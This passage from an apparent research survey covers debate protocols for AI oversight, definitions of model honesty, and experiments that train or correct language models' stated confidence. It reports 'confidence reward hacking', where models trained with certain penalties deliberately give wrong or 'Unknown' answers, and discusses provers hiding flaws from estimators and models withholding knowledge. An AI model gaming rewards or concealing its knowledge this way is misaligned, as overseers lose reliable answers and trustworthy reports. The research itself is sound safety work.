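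Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise. Let z be the right answers to the subclaims, and M the rule that combines them. Let z′ be answers drawn at random, in any way that makes each one wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such way of drawing z′,

$$
\Pr[M(z')\ne M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.
$$

The argument about intervals has ρ = 10, because a 0.1 chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

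Arguments from many pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 600 studies support it, and 400 do. To remove the majority, an estimator has to discredit 100 of the 400. If it picks them at random, it discredits each supporting study with probability 1/4 and overturns the conclusion with probability 1, so ρ is 4. If only 301 studies supported the drug, discrediting one at random would be enough, and ρ would be 301.

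The definition explains why the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator's probability for a claim is off by 0.4. It can stay consistent only if its probability for some subclaim is off by at least 0.1. The honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, and the next round has four times the stakes. The estimator therefore doesn't reduce its loss by postponing it, because it loses as much from an error of 0.1 in that round as it would have lost from an error of 0.4 in the round before.

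### The error in the 2025 version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, was wrong. That version defined stability by limiting the change in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits the change in each subclaim's marginal probability, the overall chance that it is true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

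The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose nine studies all support a drug, and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that five or more studies are flawed is about 0.1%. But the estimator could instead assign an 18% chance to exactly five studies, picked at random, being flawed, and an 82% chance to none being flawed. Each study still has a 10% chance of being flawed, since 0.18 × 5/9 = 0.10, but the chance that a majority are flawed is now 18%. Once one study turns out to be flawed, each of the others has a 50% chance of being flawed too, so a 10% limit on conditional errors would exclude this estimator. The theorem has to cover it, because the prover can challenge only one subclaim's probability at a time.

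Brown-Cohen and Irving had hoped that combining evidence would make errors shrink. To explain the original version, their *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of an estimator that assigns each subclaim 90% and should then assign the main claim 95%. The corrected definition rules this out, because all the evidence might be wrong at once. Similarly, an independent note on the 2025 version, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, gives a formula by which any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces if the errors have a correlation of just 0.01.

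### What the theorem guarantees

Let x be a question, L(x) its right answer, A(x) the prover's answer and R the prover's total reward. The first guarantee, *completeness*, protects honest provers. Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its arguments are ρ-stable, with each condition failing for at most a share γ of questions. Then an honest strategy exists that, for at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, earns

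$$
\mathbb E[R]\ge\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}
$$

against any estimator, however much computing power it has.

*Soundness* limits what dishonest provers can earn, and it needs neither condition. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward over all questions to

$$
\mathbb E[R]\le\frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.
$$

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover who is always right earns at least 1/4096. A prover who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/4096 + η, so the first prover is guaranteed to earn more only if η is below about 0.000024.

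The soundness proof builds the estimator with a version of the multicalibration correction algorithm, using tests that draw on the prover's abilities. The prover's reward in each round is one of these tests, so once every test has an advantage below δ, the prover can gain at most 2δ per round on average.

If questions have n bits, the estimator needs at most

$$
O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)
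$$

gates, each of which may run the prover once. The exponential factor arises because q subclaims have 2^q combinations of answers, and the estimator gives a probability to each. The factor $q2^{3q}$ is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 1.2 billion for nine. For the 600 drug studies it is more than $10^{544}$, so a prover can't present them all in one round.

This is awkward because debate saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q. With nine unanimous studies at every step, ρ is 1.8 and the estimator is large. A five-round argument then has 9⁵, or 59,049, pieces at the bottom, but training needs only about 1.8⁵, or 19, debates to get a useful signal, ignoring constant factors.

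### From the theorem to real training

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a feasible way to find it. Each correction in the proof uses the correct answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to compute, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their algorithm "cannot be run". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suspects that exponential time is unavoidable but lists the question as open. Ordinary training might still find a good estimator, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

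The estimator also has to suit the particular prover, which keeps changing during training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. They prove that if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds well, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions at every equilibrium. But for ρ = 4 and five rounds, this requires each completeness condition to fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million.

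Many important arguments may not be stable. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 explanation, Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation, because it also rejects honest arguments in which every step has to be right. The correction allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, but long chains of necessary steps are still a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The theorem also assumes the human's verdicts are correct, so it doesn't protect against people's systematic mistakes. In reply to another comment, Irving explained that the prover and estimator need similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator.

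*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes some of these difficulties by replacing the estimator with a challenger. The challenger can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim at random. If a prover claims that 400 of 600 studies support a drug but most don't, at least 100 of the 400 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. Over d rounds the chance of catching the prover is at least $1/\rho^d$, or 1/1024 for ρ = 4 and five rounds, so the debate has to run many times. But honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do asymptotically better on such arguments if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

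Their result covers the same class of stable arguments, so people can check these arguments without anyone stating a probability. Prover-estimator debate is still a useful example of how a system can report probabilities without knowing, or having an opinion about, which subclaim is false.

The only training experiment so far was unsuccessful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, with stronger language models in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator on the Brier score after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between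 the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the verdicts were noisy. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

### Provably honest instead of provably correct

Completeness requires a prover that can answer every subclaim. If the model can only guess, the theorem doesn't ensure that the debate returns the model's best guess. UK AISI therefore asks whether a protocol could guarantee honesty, which should be easier than guaranteeing correctness.

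Its first, tentative definition of honesty uses small circuits that can call on the model's abilities at any step. The model is honest if no such circuit can distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect runs more than slightly better than chance. The idea is that a model that could have detected its own mistakes should have avoided them. For example, suppose a model that can multiply is asked to factor various numbers and sometimes gives false factors. Multiplying the factors shows which answers are wrong, so the model fails. Now suppose a model can't factor N, and guesses yes or no on the same-digit question when N ends in 1. This model passes, because it has no way to tell its right guesses from its wrong ones.

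This definition catches some withheld knowledge that a weak outcome test would miss. If the model can factor N but guesses at random, a circuit can use that ability to work out which guesses are right. A circuit can also expose a model that can see a subtle bug but gives the verdict its evaluator would give, provided that the model's other verdicts are often correct. In practice, an auditor would have to find the circuit and know the right answers, which rules out a direct test on latent questions. A theorem about debate could guarantee honesty without such a test.

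Taken literally, though, the definition gives some wrong results. A model that factors every N but always gives the opposite of the right answer passes, because it has no correct runs to distinguish from incorrect ones. A model that gives its best guess to every question fails if it is right 95% of the time about geography and 50% about history, because a circuit can separate many of its correct and incorrect runs by topic. The definition also ignores stated confidence, so a model that guesses but claims to be certain passes.

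All of these problems disappear if the model also reports the probability that its answer is right, and the circuits test those probabilities for errors. This is multicalibration with auditors that can use the model's abilities. The model with uneven knowledge passes by reporting 0.95 for geography and 0.5 for history, and the guesser has to report 0.5. The model that always gives the opposite answer has to report 0, which reveals the right answer. Even then, the exchange may not be safe, because an honest debate can disclose unwanted information in its transcript, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

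### A target for Bayesian predictors

UK AISI makes a related suggestion for *Scientist AI*, a design for a system that predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its central component is a Predictor that gives probabilities to statements. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training it to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on a fixed set of data (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026).

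The data would record most texts as "someone claimed X" rather than as X. The Predictor could then treat a question about whether a claim is true differently from a question about what a particular author would write, which would avoid the inconsistency in the two-author example. Bengio and colleagues have specified what this labelling step must achieve but have not yet given an algorithm for it.

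The Predictor is called honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic (not rewarded for the effects of its answers). Its reports don't have to match a belief it held beforehand. They can be wrong, because the prior may be poor, the data may be insufficient, and limited computing power makes the approximation imperfect.

That last allowance needs a limit, since otherwise a lack of computing power could excuse any error. Exact Bayesian inference generally takes exponential time, even for networks of modest size. UK AISI therefore suggests requiring only that the Predictor's outputs be outcome indistinguishable from the true posterior. Answers drawn from the posterior would replace real outcomes in the definition of outcome indistinguishability.

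On the same-digit question, a posterior that accounts for everything that follows from arithmetic always gives the right answer, 0 or 1. The standard therefore works as it does with real outcomes. A Predictor can meet it without being able to factor N, but not if it ignores N's last digit.

The posterior also covers latent questions, which a record of outcomes does not. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, it assigns a probability to whether the sun was shining. But a direct test would need answers drawn from the posterior, and the weaker standard was meant to avoid that infeasible computation. A Predictor that met the standard could still be wrong about the sun if its prior was misleading. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem addresses a different problem, the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It limits the probability of this on the assumption that such Predictors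 are rare to begin with, and it measures danger by the same posterior.

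## Experiments that train or correct stated probabilities

Researchers have tried several ways of improving the probabilities that language models report. One is to reward the model with a proper scoring rule during training. Another is to penalise it for every sure profit that a bettor could make from its answers. A third is to leave the model unchanged and correct the probabilities it reports.

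| Method | Probability that changes | Right answers needed | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule as reward | the confidence the model writes | for every training question | 7 billion parameters |
| Training against a bettor | the model's first-token probability | for some claims, to keep training stable | 7 billion parameters |
| Outside correction | a separate predictor's estimate | for a representative sample of answers | 8 billion parameters |

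These are small models. The strongest ones already give probabilities that fit together well, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on them.

### How overconfident the models were

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models put 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

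Errors in both directions partly cancel in the average. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they were right much more often, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Lowering every report by 9 points would fix the overall average but make the reports on the easy questions worse.

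Sorting questions by how many answers turned out wrong is a slightly unfair test, because nobody can do it before the results are in. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a set of questions whose difficulty is visible in the question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age and asks for a guess at the age of death, along with the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability for any guess. The models reported an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

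The five reasoning models among the 11 were already good at LifeEval, reporting 53.5% on average where 54.2% was correct. The other six reported 66.5% where 52.8% was correct. But a model can calculate this kind of probability from life tables, which it may have seen in training, so the reasoning models' success may not carry over to questions without a formula.

### Rewarding the right answer and the right confidence

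Some overconfidence probably comes from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful correct answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

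$$
R=a-(q-a)^2.
$$

For an answer that has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$
\mathbb E[R]=p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.
$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states a confidence of p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model reports 0.8. For an answer with a 30% chance, it is 0.09 if the model reports 0.3 and −0.40 if it reports 1.

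On the same-digit question, when N ends in 1, a model that can't factor N has an expected score of 0.25 whichever answer it gives, if it states a confidence of 1/2. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a given answer is either right or wrong, but say a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it. Like other training on proper scores, their method works whether or not the model has a credence.

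They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
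|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate that gave 100% confidence to every answer would get the same two scores.

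With the new reward, the Brier score fell to 0.21. Most of that improvement came from the model learning how often it is right overall, because reporting 0.62 for every answer would already score about 0.24. The rest came from telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which the model did moderately well.

In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the new reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy, which was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. On other subjects the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, which is still large. The reports are reliable for the mixture of questions the model trained on and considerably less reliable elsewhere.

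Damani and colleagues paired the new reward with a prompt to reason about uncertainty, so part of the benefit might come from that extra reasoning. When they gave the same prompt to the model rewarded only for right answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip this reasoning, its error was 0.09, so the reward matters much more than the prompt.

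The training also made the model's probabilities more coherent, although the reward scores each answer separately. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. At most one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, as they should for a predictor that passes enough outcome tests. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than after training with the ordinary reward.

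### Deliberately wrong answers

Replacing the Brier penalty with another proper score can ruin the answers. With the log score, a model that honestly reports p expects

$$
p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).
$$

At p = 1/2 this is −0.19. The model can do better by writing something that is sure to be marked wrong and reporting a confidence near 0, which scores about 0. On the same-digit question it doesn't know whether "yes" or "no" is wrong, but it can write "unknown". The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

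The log penalty has no upper limit, so a model that is honestly doubtful does best by making sure its answer is wrong. If it reports a confidence of 0.01, a right answer scores 1 + ln 0.01, or −3.6, while a wrong one scores −0.01. Giving the log penalty less weight shrinks the range of questions where a wrong answer scores higher but never eliminates it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and prove a general condition for avoiding it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the rewards are proper, an honest model expects

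$$
V(c)=c\,f(c)+(1-c)\,g(c),\qquad V'(c)=f(c)-g(c).
$$

The other terms of the derivative cancel because, under a proper rule, a small change in the report alone has no first-order effect on the expected reward at the optimum. Better answers therefore never lower the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. For the reward of Damani and colleagues, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, which is never negative. A bounded penalty can still fail if it has too much weight. If we double the Brier penalty, the difference becomes 4c − 1, which is negative below a confidence of 1/4, and a deliberately wrong answer then has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is under 50%.

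Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed from each question, which makes a question harder if the passages were relevant. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
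| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers minus the log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Right answers minus 0.19 times the log penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gives up when it estimates a low chance of success. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The weakened log penalty did no visible harm, which makes sense because it favours a deliberately wrong answer only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%.

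However, the theory doesn't reliably predict when hacking will occur, because it identifies the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and training may fall short of that behaviour or overshoot it. On one set of mathematics problems, both the log penalty and the doubled Brier penalty drove accuracy to zero, even though a model would have earned more by answering the problems it could probably solve. On another set, doubling the Brier penalty changed almost nothing, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems and could have earned more by giving up on many of them.

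A model that writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and honest, and no distinguisher could refute its report. All the tests of truthful reporting assess only the probability attached to an answer, so evaluators also have to check that the answers are still useful.

Rewards can leave models with different biases even when an honest report is optimal under all of them. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally ended up more overconfident. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might come closer to the optimum.

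Every version of this method needs someone to mark the answers. On latent questions, an evaluator would have to mark them by opinion, so the model would learn to predict that opinion.

### Training against a bettor

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit whatever the truth is, so it can be scored without knowing the correct answers. Dragonevskiy used this to train models towards coherence. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to "this pump will fail within 30 days" and 0.35 to "it will not". A bettor can sell the model a ticket on each statement at those prices, where a ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, and gain 0.075 per ticket. Training can lower that profit directly.

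The initial case for the training experiments was mixed. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit from questions in a single format was below 0.05, and it was at most 0.024 for all four models tested. Dragonevskiy found larger profits, averaging up to 0.15 per ticket, from asking the same question in two formats, but only in a later analysis of the data. Dragonevskiy then wrote new criteria for the training experiments before running them, and kept these in dated files on the author's own computer, not in a public registry.

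The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer yes-or-no questions about real facts. The control runs used only this training, while a second group of runs added a penalty equal to the bettor's profit from negations and from changes of format. The second and third columns of the table below show averages over four runs per group. The last column comes from a follow-up with ten runs.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and Brier penalty |
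|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

The bettor's profit on the negation questions almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model's answers to questions such as "A is taller than B and B is taller than C, so is A taller than C?" became no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, neither of which gives the bettor any profit. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer depended on whether the claims were true.

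The follow-up added a Brier penalty on claims in the bets that were known to be true or false, and eight of the ten runs then met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. One of the other two missed it narrowly. The Brier penalty may not fully explain this result, because the follow-up also saved the model at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on separate test questions.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the bettor more cleanly. With the Brier penalty and no bettor, the profit from two formats was 0.137, no lower than the 0.116 in the follow-up's control group. With both, it was 0.041. The bettor therefore reduced this profit when training on right answers alone didn't, as the theorem about two authors with different styles would suggest. For negations, the Brier penalty alone removed more than half the profit, since a model that learns that a claim is true and its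 negation false leaves a bettor little to exploit.

The gains extended to wordings that weren't in training. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the profit from a new negation phrase was 0.005, compared with 0.126 in the control group. A small network also learned to play the bettor. Given four genuine bets and four decoys on unrelated claims, all unlabeled, it learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine ones. That would matter for ordinary text, which doesn't come with a list of logically related claims.

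Qwen2.5-7B was harder to train. The profit from negations fell to zero, but accuracy on facts collapsed to 51% in one of four runs, even with the Brier penalty. This did not happen in four short exploratory runs with other settings.

More basically, a model can look coherent just by giving extreme answers. Before this training, at least 90% of the 7B model's answers on most types of question were at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. Low profit alone is therefore weak evidence of success. If a developer used this penalty on latent questions, with no known answers to constrain the model, they could not tell if its answers had become consistent but meaningless.

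All these measurements used the probability of the model's first output token. Dragonevskiy didn't test whether the confidence a model writes when asked also became more coherent, and earlier experiments found that this written confidence can differ a great deal from the token probability.

### Correcting the number from outside

A company that can't or doesn't want to retrain its model can learn from experience how often the model is right in different circumstances. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the multicalibration algorithm to this problem in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*.

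Loan records can be grouped by fields such as age or region, but a prompt is just text, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They also had to keep the algorithm from fitting random variation. With 1,000 marked answers, a group that contains 5% of them has 50, or about five at each of ten confidence levels, and a frequency estimated from five answers can easily be off by 0.2. They therefore corrected all the confidences in a group above or below a given level together, so each correction was based on more answers.

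Hansen et al. (2024), in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well multicalibrated already, meaning that they are also calibrated within subgroups of the data. Multicalibration post-processing was more useful for initially poorly calibrated models and for large language models.

Fedorova and colleagues extended the method in October 2026 by adding groups based on the model's reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks and then asked it, in a separate request, whether each answer was correct. The relative probabilities of "True" and "False" gave an initial score. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it contains expressions of uncertainty, a retracted claim or several answers presented as plausible. The algorithm then corrected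 the score within these ten groups and within 27 to 42 topics.

The table gives Brier scores on new questions. The second row is what a constant report of the model's overall accuracy would score.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant report | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Calibrated overall | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
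| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, the initial score did hardly better than a constant, even after ordinary calibration. Nearly all the useful information came from the groups, and the reasoning groups contributed more than the topics did. They contributed least on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts, where the model was right only 21% of the time.

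The earlier example about computer security shows where the improvement comes from. The topic-corrected predictor's average was about 76%, but accuracy was 50.0% where Qwen3-8B had considered several answers and 90.6% elsewhere. The groups contain only 34 and 53 answers, but a 40-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The 76% came from the corrector, not from Qwen3-8B. The correction doesn't change the model, so a user who asks it how sure it is will get the same reply as before. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the model itself learned to write a better number. This difference may not matter to someone who only needs to decide whether to trust an answer, and the separate classifier in those experiments did nearly as well on HotpotQA as the retrained model. But a reliable corrector isn't evidence that the model is honest, because it would work just as well on a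 model that always lied about its confidence, as long as the lies, or the reasoning behind them, followed a pattern.

A clear advantage of leaving the model alone is that its training never rewards a good score from the corrector, so it has no incentive to hide signs of doubt in its reasoning. The corrector can use the reasoning even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as it is statistically related to the model's errors.

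However, a corrector fits only one population of questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the full correction to MMLU and applied it to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.259, compared with 0.109 for a correction fitted to PopQA itself. Correcting by topic alone gave 0.468, worse than the uncorrected 0.382. Reasoning groups transferred better than topics, probably because "expresses uncertainty" means much the same thing in any subject. Still, every new population needs its own marked answers, which latent questions don't have.

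### Errors outside the list of groups

Calibration depends on more than topic and reasoning habits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured the calibration of multiple-choice answers in many languages. For a Llama 3 model, the average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in 14 other languages, where its confidence was mostly too low. The multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. A corrector fitted to English benchmarks can't detect the errors in other languages, however carefully someone chooses its topics.

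Adding languages to the list would help, but the list would still be far from covering all efficient tests. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and any set of those combinations defines a group, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ groups, each easy to compute from the labels. By Noarov and Roth's bound, multicalibration for all of them with an error of 0.01 would take about 8 million marked answers, before constant and logarithmic factors. Fedorova and colleagues evaluated their correctors on fewer than 15,000. Efficient tests can also use anything else that a small program could compute from the question and the reasoning, beyond these ten labels.

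The Brier reward favours any pattern that improves the model's reports, including patterns no researcher has thought of, so it doesn't need a list of them. But training isn't guaranteed to find these patterns, and the calibration errors above 0.2 on unfamiliar questions show that it missed some large ones.

On the same-digit question, suppose a corrector has one group for arithmetic and another for hesitant reasoning. If hesitation is unrelated to N's last digit, the constant report of 1/4 is right on average in both groups, so the corrector could leave it unchanged. Someone would have to add the last digit to the list of features that define groups, and for most questions nobody knows what the equivalent feature is.
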